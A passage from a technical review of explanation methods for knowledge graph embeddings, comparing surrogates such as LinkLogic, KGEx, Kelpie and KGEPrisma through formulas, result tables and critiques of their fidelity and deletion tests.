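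Alignment can also be accidental, which may be why being born in Cluj-Napoca counts in favour of crucifixion. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 (1/√100). With 5,000 samples, the sampling error of a correlation is only about 0.014, so drawing more samples would not remove such a coincidence.

#### Speed and false facts

A later dissertation, *Explanation Generation for Conversational Recommendation Systems based on Knowledge Embeddings* (Polleti, 2022), found that the surrogate took two to three minutes per explanation, which was too slow for its intended use in a chatbot that recommended university courses. Polleti replaced the surrogate with a search for a path between the student's interest and the course, but still used the embedding to fill in missing facts. The chatbot could then explain 79.3% of its recommendations, compared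 with 42.3% using the original graph alone.

The added facts can be false. The system recommended the course "Heavy Construction" to a student interested in medicine because the course was about work accidents, which, like medicine, was classed under health. Polleti argues that even a nonsensical explanation is useful because it gives the student grounds to reject the recommendation, which is true if the student notices that the explanation is nonsense.

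### LinkLogic: from single answers to path scores

KELIX records only the top answer to each query, so it cannot detect a change that makes "rabbi" less plausible but leaves it in first place. Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, replaced these answers with continuous scores and added paths of two links. LinkLogic also alters both the head and the tail:

ĥ = h + α · N(0, σ_h² I), t̂ = t + α · N(0, σ_t² I)

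N(0, σ² I) is random noise with the same spread σ on every coordinate. LinkLogic sets σ_h from the average squared distance between h and the vectors of similar entities, and sets σ_t the same way for t. With α = 1, the value used in the LinkLogic experiments, the noise moves a vector by about the distance to a typical neighbour. This avoids choosing one noise level for the whole embedding space, but the samples are as spread out as the real entities nearby.

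Each explanatory feature is a path P of l links, with the score

S(P) = (1/l) Σ_j −log(1 − f_j)

where f_j is the embedding's plausibility for link j, between 0 and 1. A single link with a plausibility of 0.9 scores 2.30, and one with 0.99 scores 4.61. Because the formula takes an average, a strong link can compensate for a doubtful one. A path with plausibilities of 0.99 and 0.5 scores 2.65, more than a path whose two links both have 0.9, although a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step.

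LinkLogic selects the highest-scoring paths that touch the head or the tail, recomputes their scores for 1,000 noisy copies, and fits a lasso:

minimise Σ_i ( y_i − Σ_j x_ij β_j )² + λ Σ_j β_j, with every β_j ≥ 0

Here y_i is the score of the triple to explain in copy i, and x_ij is the score of path j in the same copy. The paths with positive coefficients form the explanation. As in GraphLIME, the coefficients can't be negative, but in LinkLogic they have a clear direction, since a positive coefficient means the triple becomes more plausible as the path does. Without negative coefficients, LinkLogic cannot give reasons against a prediction, whereas KELIX can. LinkLogic produces an explanation in less than ten seconds.

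#### The Mozart family

Kumar-Singh and colleagues tested the method on ComplEx and FB13, whose relations include "parent", "child" and "spouse". One of their examples explains why Leopold Mozart is a parent of Maria, the sister of Wolfgang:

| Paths available | Path in the explanation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All | Leopold → child → Maria | 0.983 |
| All | Maria → parent → Anna | 0.534 |
| All except Leopold → child → Maria | Maria → parent → Anna → spouse → Leopold | 0.550 |
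| All except Leopold → child → Maria | Leopold → child → Wolfgang | 0.329 |
| All except Leopold → child → Maria | Maria → parent → Anna | 0.312 |
| All except Leopold → child → Maria | Leopold → spouse → Anna → child → Maria | 0.300 |
| All except Leopold → child → Maria | Leopold → ethnicity → Bavarians | 0.061 |

The first explanation is a tautology, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues included it as a check. In 895 families with two children, the reversed fact ranked first 95% of the time. ComplEx makes this easy. If the vector for "child" is the complex conjugate of the vector r for "parent", which means that its imaginary parts have the opposite sign, the two scores are always equal:

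Re( Σ_i t_i r̄_i h̄_i ) = Re( Σ_i h_i r_i t̄_i )

LinkLogic correctly detects that the two scores move together. But ComplEx doesn't use the "child" fact to score the "parent" fact. It computes both scores from the same vectors and gets the same number. A high coefficient can therefore show that two statements are nearly equivalent for the model, without showing that one is a reason for the other.

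#### An R² of 0.29

To measure fidelity, Kumar-Singh and colleagues computed R² on noisy copies that the surrogate hadn't seen. R² is the share of the variation in the embedding's score that the surrogate accounts for. They took 100 facts for each of the 13 relations and made false versions by replacing the tail, either with an entity of the same type or with any entity at all:

| Triples | Mean plausibility | Mean number of paths | Mean R² |
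|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.77 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| False, tail of the right type | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| False, tail of any type | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At an R² of 0.29, the surrogate explains less than a third of the variation in the score, and its typical error is 84% (√0.71) of the error we would make by always guessing the average. Some of the unexplained variation may be nonlinear, and some may depend on directions in the embedding space that none of the candidate paths follow. The listed paths may still be real influences, since a weak fit doesn't make every coefficient wrong. But two short, sensible paths look complete, and readers can't tell from them how weak the fit is, so a system that shows such explanations should show R² next to them.

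Fits also differed between relations, which the average doesn't show. They were best for family relations, and the Mozart example reached 0.703, which corresponds to a reduction of about 45% in the typical error. Relations like cause of death may have no good path to find, because knowing someone's family reveals little about how they died.

Kumar-Singh and colleagues interpret the results for false triples as a "reluctance" to explain them. The scale of the scores may account for part of this. If noise raises a plausibility from 0.01 to 0.05, the transformed score increases by only 0.04, whereas a rise from 0.77 to 0.95 increases it by 1.53. The surrogate therefore had very little variation to explain for false triples, and a lasso penalty of fixed size removes small effects first. The embedding had also already rejected most of these triples, so the experiment contained few false facts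 that the embedding rated as plausible, which are the ones people most need explained.

#### The parents benchmark

Earlier studies had judged explanations by a handful of examples, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues built a benchmark of 6,260 parent-child links. For each link, it lists the paths that count as common-sense explanations. A path gets a confidence of 1 if it implies the link and 0.5 if it only suggests it. If the link is that Leopold is Maria's parent, the path from Maria to her brother Wolfgang and then to his parent Leopold gets 1, because the benchmark defines siblings as sharing both parents. The path from Maria to her mother Anna and then to Anna's spouse Leopold gets 0.5, since Anna's husband might not be Maria's father. The single link from Leopold to Wolfgang also gets 1, although by itself it implies nothing about Maria.

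By this standard, LinkLogic's top-ranked path was about 40% more relevant than the top path from a simple baseline that ranks paths by how plausible their links are. The lead shrank when the comparison included more paths. LinkLogic's explanations were also less repetitive. In large families, the baseline listed a path for every sibling, while LinkLogic's explanations stayed about the same length.

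*RAW-Explainer* distinguishes explanations of a phenomenon, which identify patterns that support the true answer, from explanations of a model. The parents benchmark measures the first kind. An embedding might score Maria's parentage in a way that no person would accept, and an explainer faithful to that embedding would then do badly on the benchmark.

Another experiment gives better evidence about the model. FB13 has no "sibling" relation, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues added one and retrained ComplEx. After retraining, the top two paths in the Mozart explanation both involved Wolfgang, and across the 895 families the path through the sibling became more common than the path through the other parent. This is consistent with the model having learned the new relation, although the change also added sibling paths for LinkLogic to choose from.

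Before that change, some explanations contained false facts that were informative about the embedding. One explained Anne Frank's link to her mother with "Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank", although Margot was Anne's sister. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that ComplEx had no sibling relation and used another symmetric relation, "spouse", in its place. Ten explanations contained such pairs, and ComplEx assigned six of the pairs to "sibling" after the retraining. A developer could learn from this error, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know about the Frank family.

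These results come from one embedding model, one dataset and one relation. Most family links appear in the graph in both directions, so the explanations mostly cover facts that the model had already been trained on in some form. Kumar-Singh and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Rules that name particular things

A path such as "parent, then religion" applies to any family and any religion, so it can't express a rule that names a specific country and language, such as "people with British nationality speak English". Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested whether rules with such constants make better surrogates.

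The method uses a threshold to turn the embedding's scores into true-or-false labels. A program called AMIE then searches the graph for Horn rules that predict these labels. It keeps rules of up to three statements that make at least two correct predictions and are right at least 10% of the time. These rules become the features of a logistic regression.

Galárraga also varied the region that each surrogate covers. A global surrogate covers all triples with a given relation. A local one covers a cluster of triples that lie close together in the embedding space, and the narrowest covers only triples that share an entity with the fact being explained. The table shows the ROC-AUC on FB15k-237, a version of FB15k with 237 relations. ROC-AUC is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a triple the embedding accepts than to one it rejects, so 0.5 is chance. HolE is another embedding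 model.

| Rules | Region | ComplEx | TransE | HolE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constants | Global | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Without constants | Cluster | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Without constants | Single fact | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| With constants | Global | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| With constants | Cluster | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| With constants | Single fact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Constants made a large difference and also increased the number of relations the method could explain. With ComplEx, that number rose from 18 to 58 for global rules, so the averages of 0.71 and 0.93 come from different sets of relations. On two other datasets, AMIE found no usable rules without constants.

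However, the published method has a problem: its features can reveal the classification that the logistic regression has to predict. When a rule correctly predicts a triple, the corresponding feature takes the sign of the embedding model's classification of that triple. If the code treats test triples in the same way, the surrogate can predict the classification from the signs of its inputs. Adding rules would then raise the ROC-AUC simply because fewer triples would have all-zero features.

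Local surrogates had mixed results. When the rules contained no constants, they did slightly worse than global surrogates, which Galárraga attributes to general rules needing varied data. With constants, they made little difference to ROC-AUC on FB15k-237 but improved the ranking of possible subjects. For ComplEx, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rose from 0.31 with a global surrogate to 0.44 with surrogates for single facts. MRR is the average of 1/rank, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, the same measure fell from 0.93 to 0.38. LIME's assumption that a simple model fits better in a smaller region did not hold reliably here, possibly because a smaller region also leaves fewer examples from which to learn rules.

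Adding constants to the rules improves the surrogate but makes it much larger. For TransE, the number of global rules rose from about 1,000 to 193,000, and 134,000 of them had a non-zero weight in the surrogate. Nobody can read a whole model of that size. A person can read the few rules with the highest weights, but the surrogate's fidelity is that of all the rules together.

Some individual rules are still revealing. For ComplEx, one of the highest-weighted rules was that authors are male, which suggests that the embedding reproduces a gender bias in its data. The rules also differed between models. Both TransE and ComplEx had rules for predicting US nationality, but TransE's referred to being born in Chicago and ComplEx's referred to having lived in Brooklyn. ComplEx had global rules with constants for 47 relations, but it shared rules with TransE for only three of them.

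Galárraga suggests that the two embeddings rely on different information. But many of the rules overlap, because people born in Chicago have often lived in other American places too, and minor differences can change which of the overlapping rules a logistic regression gives weight to. Galárraga also says that the rules reflect regularities and do not show what caused a prediction.

### KGEx: training small embeddings on parts of the graph

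*KGEx* (Baltatzis and Costabello, 2023) explains a prediction by training many small embedding models on different parts of the graph around it. A fact counts as important if the models that had it in their training data tend to rank the predicted triple highly.

KGEx collects all the facts that involve the head or tail of the predicted triple. It adds a few random facts with the same relation, along with their surroundings, to help the small embeddings it will train learn that relation. On FB15k-237, this gives about 1,800 facts for each prediction. KGEx then splits the facts at random into subsets and trains a small embedding, called a student, on each one, with the original embedding as the teacher. It repeats the splitting and training 50 to 200 times for each explanation. A fact's importance is the predicted triple's average rank across the students trained on subsets containing that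 fact, and a lower rank means the fact is more important.

The student's loss has two parts:

L = L_KGE + λ L_distil

The first part is the usual loss for training an embedding. The vectors of a head, a relation and a tail form a triangle, and the second part trains the student to match the angles of the teacher's triangle. Because angles don't depend on the number of dimensions, a student with 50 dimensions can learn from a teacher with 350.

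Unlike the other surrogates, the students are no easier to read than the original. The explanation is a ranked list of their training facts. For the prediction that jaundice is a symptom of hepatitis, the top three were:

1. Jaundice is a symptom of pancreatic cancer.
2. Abdominal pain is a symptom of hepatitis.
3. Jaundice is a symptom of malaria.

Each item in this list is readable and related to the prediction, but together the items don't form an argument. Many diseases cause jaundice, and nothing in the list distinguishes hepatitis from diseases that don't.

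#### Do the students match the original?

Baltatzis and Costabello tested the students on 100 test triples that the original embedding had ranked first. On FB15k-237, the students' MRR was 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the type of embedding. On WN18RR, it ranged from 0.24 for TransE to 0.99 for DistMult. On 100 random test triples from FB15k-237, the original embeddings had an MRR of 0.36 to 0.41, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the students.

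Even the better results are weak evidence that the students imitate their teacher. All 100 triples in the first test were true, so any embedding that learned the graph well would rank them highly. On FB15k-237, TransE students scored 0.55 with a teacher and 0.54 without one, although the teacher did help DistMult and ComplEx. On WN18RR, TransE students scored 0.24 with the teacher and 0.38 without it. Baltatzis and Costabello argue that this shows the method working as intended, because training with the teacher constrains the students to match its behaviour. But the teacher had ranked all these triples first, so the students trained with it matched its behaviour less closely than those trained without it.

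The teacher also complicates what the explanation means. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* that training an embedding on only a few facts hardly produces meaningful vectors. Vectors trained on the full graph can be used instead, but they call this data contamination because the result no longer depends only on the selected facts. They are discussing a different method, but the point also applies to KGEx, because the angles that a student copies come from a teacher trained on every fact, including those missing from the student's subset.

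Random subsets also tend to separate facts that matter together. Baltatzis and Costabello motivate KGEx with the prediction that Guy Ritchie is a film director, which they say might depend jointly on his marriage to Madonna and her being a film producer. In their published examples, KGEx split the facts into ten subsets, so any two facts reached the same student only about 10% of the time. Each fact's importance therefore comes mostly from students that lacked the other fact.

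KGEx comes closer than LinkLogic to testing which facts shaped a prediction, because it varies the training data. But it shows which facts help a new, small embedding reach the same answer, and the original embedding could have learned that answer from other facts.

### Removing the facts and retraining

The direct way to test an explanation is to delete its facts, retrain the original embedding, and see whether the prediction gets worse. Lonardi and colleagues did this for 50 test triples that ComplEx had ranked first on FB15k-237. They compared four methods that search for influential training facts, none of which is a surrogate of the kind described above. Kelpie did best, but 72% of the triples still ranked first after the removal. It chose about four facts per prediction in this test, while the others chose one. When each method removed a single fact, 78% to 96% of the triples still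 ranked first.

Explanations made up of a few facts thus rarely contained everything a prediction depended on, probably because knowledge graphs are repetitive. If a person's parents, spouse and birthplace all suggest the same religion, no single fact is necessary to predict it. LinkLogic favors short, non-redundant explanations, which are easier to read, but the paths it omits may be enough to support the prediction on their own.

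Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting an explanation's length along with its effect, because removing more facts tends to have a larger effect. They also warn that such tests provide no evidence about causes in the world. If a medical embedding predicts that a drug treats a disease, and the prediction depends on a fact about how two drugs interact, only laboratory experiments can show whether that interaction affects the treatment.

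*Hakken* (September 2026) avoids retraining by using another kind of surrogate, a GraphSAGE network trained once to estimate how a link prediction model's scores would change with a different training graph. Someone can then delete a fact, run the network again and get an estimate within seconds, even with thousands of candidates to compare. This supplies the step from facts to scores that a plain embedding lacks. However, GraphSAGE passes information along edges, so it may respond to a missing fact differently from how the original model would if retrained. An explanation would need to be checked against real retraining before anyone treated it as evidence of what the original model had used.

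## Linear and nonlinear surrogates compared on the same graph patterns

Wehner and colleagues generated KGEPrisma's explanations with three surrogates, one linear and two nonlinear, and checked the explanations by retraining the model. Unlike the GraphLIME experiments, this comparison gives every surrogate the same table of graph patterns, so it is the clearest test so far of how the surrogate's form affects the explanations. The results below are from the version published in *Machine Learning* in June 2026 and match those in the 2025 preprint.

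### From neighbouring facts to patterns

KGEPrisma assumes that entities with similar vectors have similar surroundings in the graph. Suppose an embedding predicts (Alice, knows, Bob). The method then takes five steps:

1. Join the vectors of Alice, "knows" and Bob into one long vector, and find the 40 training facts whose joined vectors are nearest to it.
2. From these facts, keep the pairs of entities that the graph links by "knows", such as Carol and Dave. For each of these positive pairs, make a negative pair by replacing one of the two with a random entity.
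3. Follow all the walks that start or end at either entity in a pair, up to a set length. Replace the other entities on each walk with their classes, so that "Carol knows Anja, who works with Dave" becomes "the head knows a person who works with the tail". Record each pattern's frequency, which is its share of all the patterns found around that pair.
4. Fit a surrogate that tells positive pairs from negative ones by these frequencies, and rank the patterns by importance.
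5. Fill the top patterns with names from the graph.

The table in step 4 has at most 80 rows, and it can easily have more columns than that. A reader can see the winning pattern in three forms:

| Form | Explanation of (Alice, knows, Bob) |
|---|---|
| Rule | If Alice knows a person who works with Bob, then Alice knows Bob |
| Instance | Alice knows Tom, and Tom works with Bob |
| Analogy | Carol knows Anja, Anja works with Dave, and Carol knows Dave |

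All three come from the same pattern, so together they count as one piece of evidence. The analogy also depends on Carol and Dave being close to Alice and Bob in the embedding space, which a reader cannot check.

### What each surrogate can detect

The linear surrogate, K-Lasso, takes its name from LIME, but in KGEPrisma it is a ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero:

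minimise Σ_i α_i (y_i − c_i · w)² + β ‖w‖²

Here y_i is 1 for a positive pair and −1 for a negative one, c_i lists the pair's pattern frequencies, and α_i gives more weight to pairs near the prediction. K-Lasso detects patterns that are, on average, more or less common in positive pairs than in negative ones.

HSIC Lasso works as it does in GraphLIME, except that the output is a yes-or-no label, so any nonlinearity has to come from the pattern frequencies. Suppose a pattern's frequency is always 0.1 in negative pairs, while in positive pairs it is 0 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The average is 0.1 in both groups, so K-Lasso cannot detect the difference, but HSIC Lasso can. HSIC Lasso still misses patterns that matter only in combination.

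The third surrogate is a collection of decision trees. Each split in a tree divides the pairs by the frequency of one pattern, and the pattern gets credit for making the two groups purer. The measure is Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − p₊² − p₋²

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative pairs. With 40 of each, the impurity is 0.5. If a split puts 30 positive and 10 negative pairs on one side and the rest on the other, each side has an impurity of 0.375, and the pattern earns 0.125. Trees can find thresholds, and they can find some combinations, because one split follows another. Their known bias is towards features with many distinct values, which in this table means long walks rather than simple properties.

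Two of the printed formulas do not fit this description. One gives distant pairs more weight than near ones, and the other gives lower scores to more useful patterns. Both are probably misprints, but only the code could show whether they are. Wehner and colleagues promised to release it on publication.

The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because the surrogates differ in more than linearity. K-Lasso spreads its weight over overlapping patterns, while HSIC Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. K-Lasso and the trees favour nearby pairs, but HSIC Lasso's formula treats all pairs alike. A linear version of HSIC Lasso, run on the same table, would have isolated the effect of nonlinearity.

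### Deleting the explanation and retraining

For each embedding and graph, Wehner and colleagues picked 30 held-out facts that the embedding ranked first. They explained each one, deleted every training fact that matched the explanation, and retrained the embedding from scratch. They measured the MRR of the 30 facts, which starts at 1. A larger drop means the deleted facts mattered more. They ran the whole test ten times.

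Deleting a fact such as (Ben, father of, David) can distort such a test if the fact is also removed from the list of known answers that rankings leave out. David then counts as a wrong answer and can push Clara down the ranking, even if the embedding has not changed. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) drew attention to this problem in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, and Wehner and colleagues avoided it by keeping the original list.

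KGEPrisma was compared with several other methods, including Kelpie and AnyBURLExplainer. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues designed Kelpie to find the smallest set of facts about an entity that, if removed, would change the embedding model's top answer (*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, 2022). Kelpie considers sets rather than single facts because several facts often support the same answer.

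Kelpie first narrows the search to about 20 facts that link the entity to something close to the answer in the graph. To test a set of facts, it adds a copy of the entity to the trained embedding and fits only the copy's vector, leaving out that set. It then compares the answer's rank with the rank it gets from a copy fitted to all the facts. Twenty facts allow 6,195 sets of up to four, so Kelpie starts with sets whose facts score well individually and stops when leaving out a set lowers the rank enough.

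This is much faster than retraining, but it keeps every other vector frozen, which can hide the effect of a missing fact, as it did with Clara and David. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) also note known problems with how Kelpie filters candidate explanations.

AnyBURLExplainer explains a prediction without using the embedding. It uses rules that a program called AnyBURL learns from the graph. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct. The method finds the most confident rule that leads to the prediction and picks one of the facts that the rule uses. Betz and colleagues found that deleting this fact did about as much damage as deleting the facts chosen by methods with full access to the embedding.

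The table shows the MRR after retraining, so lower is better. ConvE is an embedding model that computes its scores with a small convolutional network. "No deletion" means retraining on the full data from a new random start, and "random path" means deleting a random path that touches the head or the tail.

| Graph and embedding | No deletion | Random path | AnyBURLExplainer | Kelpie | K-Lasso | HSIC Lasso | Trees |
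|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
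| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Kinship, DistMult | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Kinship is a graph of family relations among 104 members of the Alyawarra, an Aboriginal Australian people. On this graph, DistMult's MRR fell to 0.64 even when nothing was deleted, so part of the damage comes from chance differences between training runs.

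### Where the nonlinear surrogates did better

The clearest gain is for DistMult on FB15k-237, where both nonlinear surrogates reached an MRR of 0.00 and K-Lasso reached 0.34. K-Lasso's explanations also pushed all the facts out of first place, so the surrogates differ in how far the facts fell. MRR would be about 0.34 if every fact dropped to third place, while an MRR that rounds to 0.00 implies a typical rank beyond 200. Lonardi and colleagues warn that MRR exaggerates small changes near the top, because a fall from first to second place lowers it as much as a fall from second to last.

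For ConvE on the same graph, HSIC Lasso scored 0.11 ± 0.09 and K-Lasso 0.41 ± 0.37. Wehner and colleagues call the ± figures variances, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because some reach 0.43 and the variance of a score between 0 and 1 cannot be much above 0.25. If so, the gap of 0.30 is about two and a half times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that HSIC Lasso did better. The trees, at 0.32 ± 0.32, did not clearly beat K-Lasso.

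The other seven rows show no general advantage for the nonlinear surrogates. Over the whole table, HSIC Lasso beat K-Lasso four times, lost four times and tied once. The trees won five times, lost three times and tied once. Many of these gaps are small, and the linear surrogate had the best score for TransE on WN18RR.

Nonlinear surrogates may do better on FB15k-237 because of how KGEPrisma counts patterns. Suppose two pairs of people each have one colleague in common, but one pair has 10 patterns around it and the other has 1,000. The frequency of the shared-colleague pattern is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.001 for the second, so a linear surrogate treats it as almost absent from the second. A tree can split just above zero and count it as present in both. If this is the reason, a linear surrogate that recorded only whether each pattern was present might do just as well, but Wehner and colleagues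 did not test this.

No method had any effect on TransE's predictions on FB15k-237, because most of the facts that it ranked first link an entity to itself. For instance, one relation links Kansas City to Kansas City. Wehner and colleagues say that TransE simply has to remember such facts, but its geometry makes even that unnecessary:

‖h + r − h‖ = ‖r‖

If the relation's vector is close to zero, the model ranks every entity as the best answer to its own query. Deleting facts about Kansas City then doesn't change the prediction, and the relevant training data are the other facts that link an entity to itself through the same relation.

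TransE on Kinship is the clearest failure for KGEPrisma. Kelpie reduced the MRR to 0.05, while KGEPrisma's best result was 0.51. Wehner and colleagues examined the explanations and found that TransE relied mostly on inverse facts, which Kelpie identified reliably. KGEPrisma often gave other patterns, which they describe as less faithful but still sensible. A reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they sounded would have missed the problem.

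### How many facts were deleted

Wehner and colleagues do not report how many facts each method deleted, and KGEPrisma's test removes every fact that matches the chosen pattern. In one example, DistMult predicts that the net worth of the actor Jesse Eisenberg (printed as "Jessica") is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma's explanation is that he performed in three films with budgets in US dollars. Such a pattern can match dozens of facts about a busy actor, and the average entity in FB15k-237 has only about 43. If the test deletes most of an entity's facts, the retrained vector will be close to random and almost any prediction about the entity will fail. An MRR of 0.00 could therefore come from a precise explanation or from a very large deletion.

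Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, measured how the number of deleted facts affects the drop in MRR. Averaged across three embeddings and four graphs, their method reduced MRR by 48% when it deleted one fact per prediction, 55% with two, 64% with four and 71% with eight. The number of deleted facts can also change which method does better. When each deleted one fact, AnyBURLExplainer reduced MRR by 49% and Kelpie by 38%, but Kelpie reached 59% when it could delete up to four.

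Lonardi and colleagues propose that one explanation should count as better than another only if it harms the prediction at least as much while deleting no more facts, and is strictly better on one of these two measures. If deleting one fact moves a prediction from first to 16th place, and deleting two facts moves it to 31st, neither explanation is better. By this standard, KGEPrisma's results do not show that it beats Kelpie. They also don't show which surrogate is better, because HSIC Lasso and the trees may have won on DistMult by choosing patterns that match more facts.

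It is also unclear what AnyBURLExplainer deleted. Wehner and colleagues say it supplies several facts per prediction, but Lonardi and colleagues list it as always supplying one. If it supplies only one, that could account for an explanation Wehner and colleagues consider senseless, that Eisenberg's net worth is in dollars because he was nominated for an award alongside Bill Hader. The nomination would make sense as half of a rule whose other half is that Hader's net worth is in dollars.

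The settings gave KGEPrisma another advantage on WN18RR. TransE predicted that "bacteria family" is the broader term for Treponemataceae, a family of bacteria. KGEPrisma explained this with a chain of three facts:

- The order Spirochaetales includes Treponemataceae.
- The division Eubacteria includes Spirochaetales.
- Eubacteria also includes "bacteria family".

AnyBURLExplainer found no such chain. Wehner and colleagues attribute KGEPrisma's success to its focus on nearby facts, but they had limited AnyBURLExplainer to rules of length two, while KGEPrisma could use walks of length three on this graph.

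The preprint says that KGEPrisma used the settings that performed best in an ablation study, which tested different versions of the method. The 2026 version says that the number of neighbours came from the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding more brings little benefit, and that the walk lengths followed earlier work on link prediction. If Wehner and colleagues chose the settings based on results on these graphs, KGEPrisma had an advantage over methods they ran without such tuning.

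Deleting all 30 explanations at once can also mix their effects. Betz and colleagues accept this for small test sets on large graphs, where the predictions rarely share entities. But in Kinship, 30 randomly chosen facts would involve about 46 of the 104 people, so facts deleted to test one prediction will often affect another.

### What the surrogate imitates

KGEPrisma fits its surrogate to labels that record whether the graph contains a fact, not to the embedding's scores. If the embedding wrongly accepts a negative pair, the pair is still labelled negative. The embedding affects the explanation only by determining which neighbours are chosen and, for K-Lasso and the trees, how they are weighted. LinkLogic fits the embedding's scores, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues could report that it accounted for less than a third of the variation in those scores. KGEPrisma has no comparable measure of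 fidelity.

The removal test cannot fill this gap, since AnyBURLExplainer often does well on it without using the embedding. A method can succeed by finding facts that almost any predictor would need. A better control would replace KGEPrisma's 40 neighbours with random facts that have the same relation. If removing the resulting explanations did as much damage as before, the embedding would have contributed little to them. Wehner and colleagues report no such control, though they found that measuring closeness by cosine instead of Euclidean distance made no meaningful difference.

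The negative pairs are also easy to recognise. Replacing Bob with a random entity may give (Alice, knows, Chicago), which a surrogate can reject because Chicago is not a person. A pattern such as "the tail has a profession" would then rank highly, although it doesn't explain why the embedding scored Bob higher than other people. The surrogate would need more specific patterns to reject harder negatives, such as people Alice doesn't know.

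The 2026 version adds an argument that KGEPrisma is robust because similar predictions share many neighbours and should therefore get similar explanations, but it gives no measurements to support this. The negative pairs are random, so even two runs on the same prediction can differ unless the random seed is fixed.

### Running time

On Kinship, KGEPrisma was about 10 to 20 times faster than AnyBURLExplainer and 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie. The comparison with Kelpie is more informative, because Kelpie has to fit new vectors for every set of facts it tests. Sun and colleagues found that Kelpie took 66 seconds per prediction on average in their tests. AnyBURLExplainer's time depends mostly on a setting, since Wehner and colleagues allowed it 100 seconds to learn rules. It learns these rules only once per graph, so the average time per explanation falls as the number of explanations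 grows.

Kinship is a favourable case for KGEPrisma because the method used only one-step walks on it. On FB15k-237 it used two-step walks, and an entity with 43 facts whose neighbours also have 43 each has about 1,850 of these. Wehner and colleagues warn that the method is much slower for highly connected entities, but they give no run times for the larger graphs.

### Direction and size of an effect

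K-Lasso's weights give the direction and size of each pattern's effect on the surrogate's output. If the pattern "the head knows a person who works with the tail" has a weight of 2, raising its frequency by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, on a scale where −1 stands for a negative pair and 1 for a positive one. But the frequencies around a pair add up to 1, so one pattern can become more common only if others become rarer, and the total change in the output depends on their weights too.

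As in GraphLIME, HSIC Lasso's weights have no direction, and neither do the trees' scores. A relevance of 0.54 from either method does not mean that the pattern adds 0.54 to the surrogate's prediction, and it cannot be compared with a K-Lasso weight. To add a direction, KGEPrisma makes the score negative if the pattern's total frequency is lower in the positive pairs than in the negative ones, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

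The sign comes from comparing averages, which a linear surrogate already uses. For the pattern whose frequency is 0 or 0.2 in positive pairs and 0.1 in negative ones, the totals are equal and the sign is positive, but a slight change in one pair could reverse it. The sign is therefore least reliable for the patterns that only a nonlinear surrogate can find. A plot of the share of positive pairs at each frequency would show the relationship, which the rule, the instance and the analogy all leave out.

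The linear surrogate is the better default for someone who wants to know whether a shared colleague makes a prediction more likely, and by how much. A nonlinear surrogate is worth running on the same table as a check, especially for a graph like FB15k-237, where entities have very different numbers of facts. If a pattern ranks high in the nonlinear surrogate but has little or no weight in the linear one, it may have a curved effect that a single coefficient can't describe.

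## Attaching meanings to the dimensions

Surrogates built on facts, paths or patterns avoid latent dimensions. One can instead keep the embedding vectors and work out what their dimensions mean. If dimension 123 reliably tracked how many links a node has, "Dimension 123 is significant" would mean "the number of links is significant", and LIME could use the embedding's dimensions as they are.

One way to attach meanings to the dimensions is to take an existing embedding and look for properties that match single dimensions or directions across several. The names then describe the model people already use, but some dimensions may have no good name. The other way is to train a new embedding whose dimensions are easier to name, but the explanation then applies to the new model, which may predict less well.

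### Matching dimensions to graph properties

Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad try both in *Explaining Node Embeddings*. They describe each node by seven properties, which they call sense features:

- degree, the number of links
- clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other
- the average degree of the neighbours
- the average clustering coefficient of the neighbours
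- eccentricity, the distance to the farthest node
- Katz centrality, which counts the walks that reach the node and gives long ones less weight
- the spread of the node's personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walker who keeps returning to one node visits the others

For a node with embedding y and properties f, each scaled to between 0 and 1, they compute an "Explain matrix":

E = y fᵀ / (‖y‖ ‖f‖)

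Row i stands for a dimension and column j for a property, and they interpret the entry E_ij as how much property j defines dimension i. Suppose a node has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a degree of 0.8 and a clustering coefficient of 0.6. Both lists have length 1, so the matrix is:

| | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
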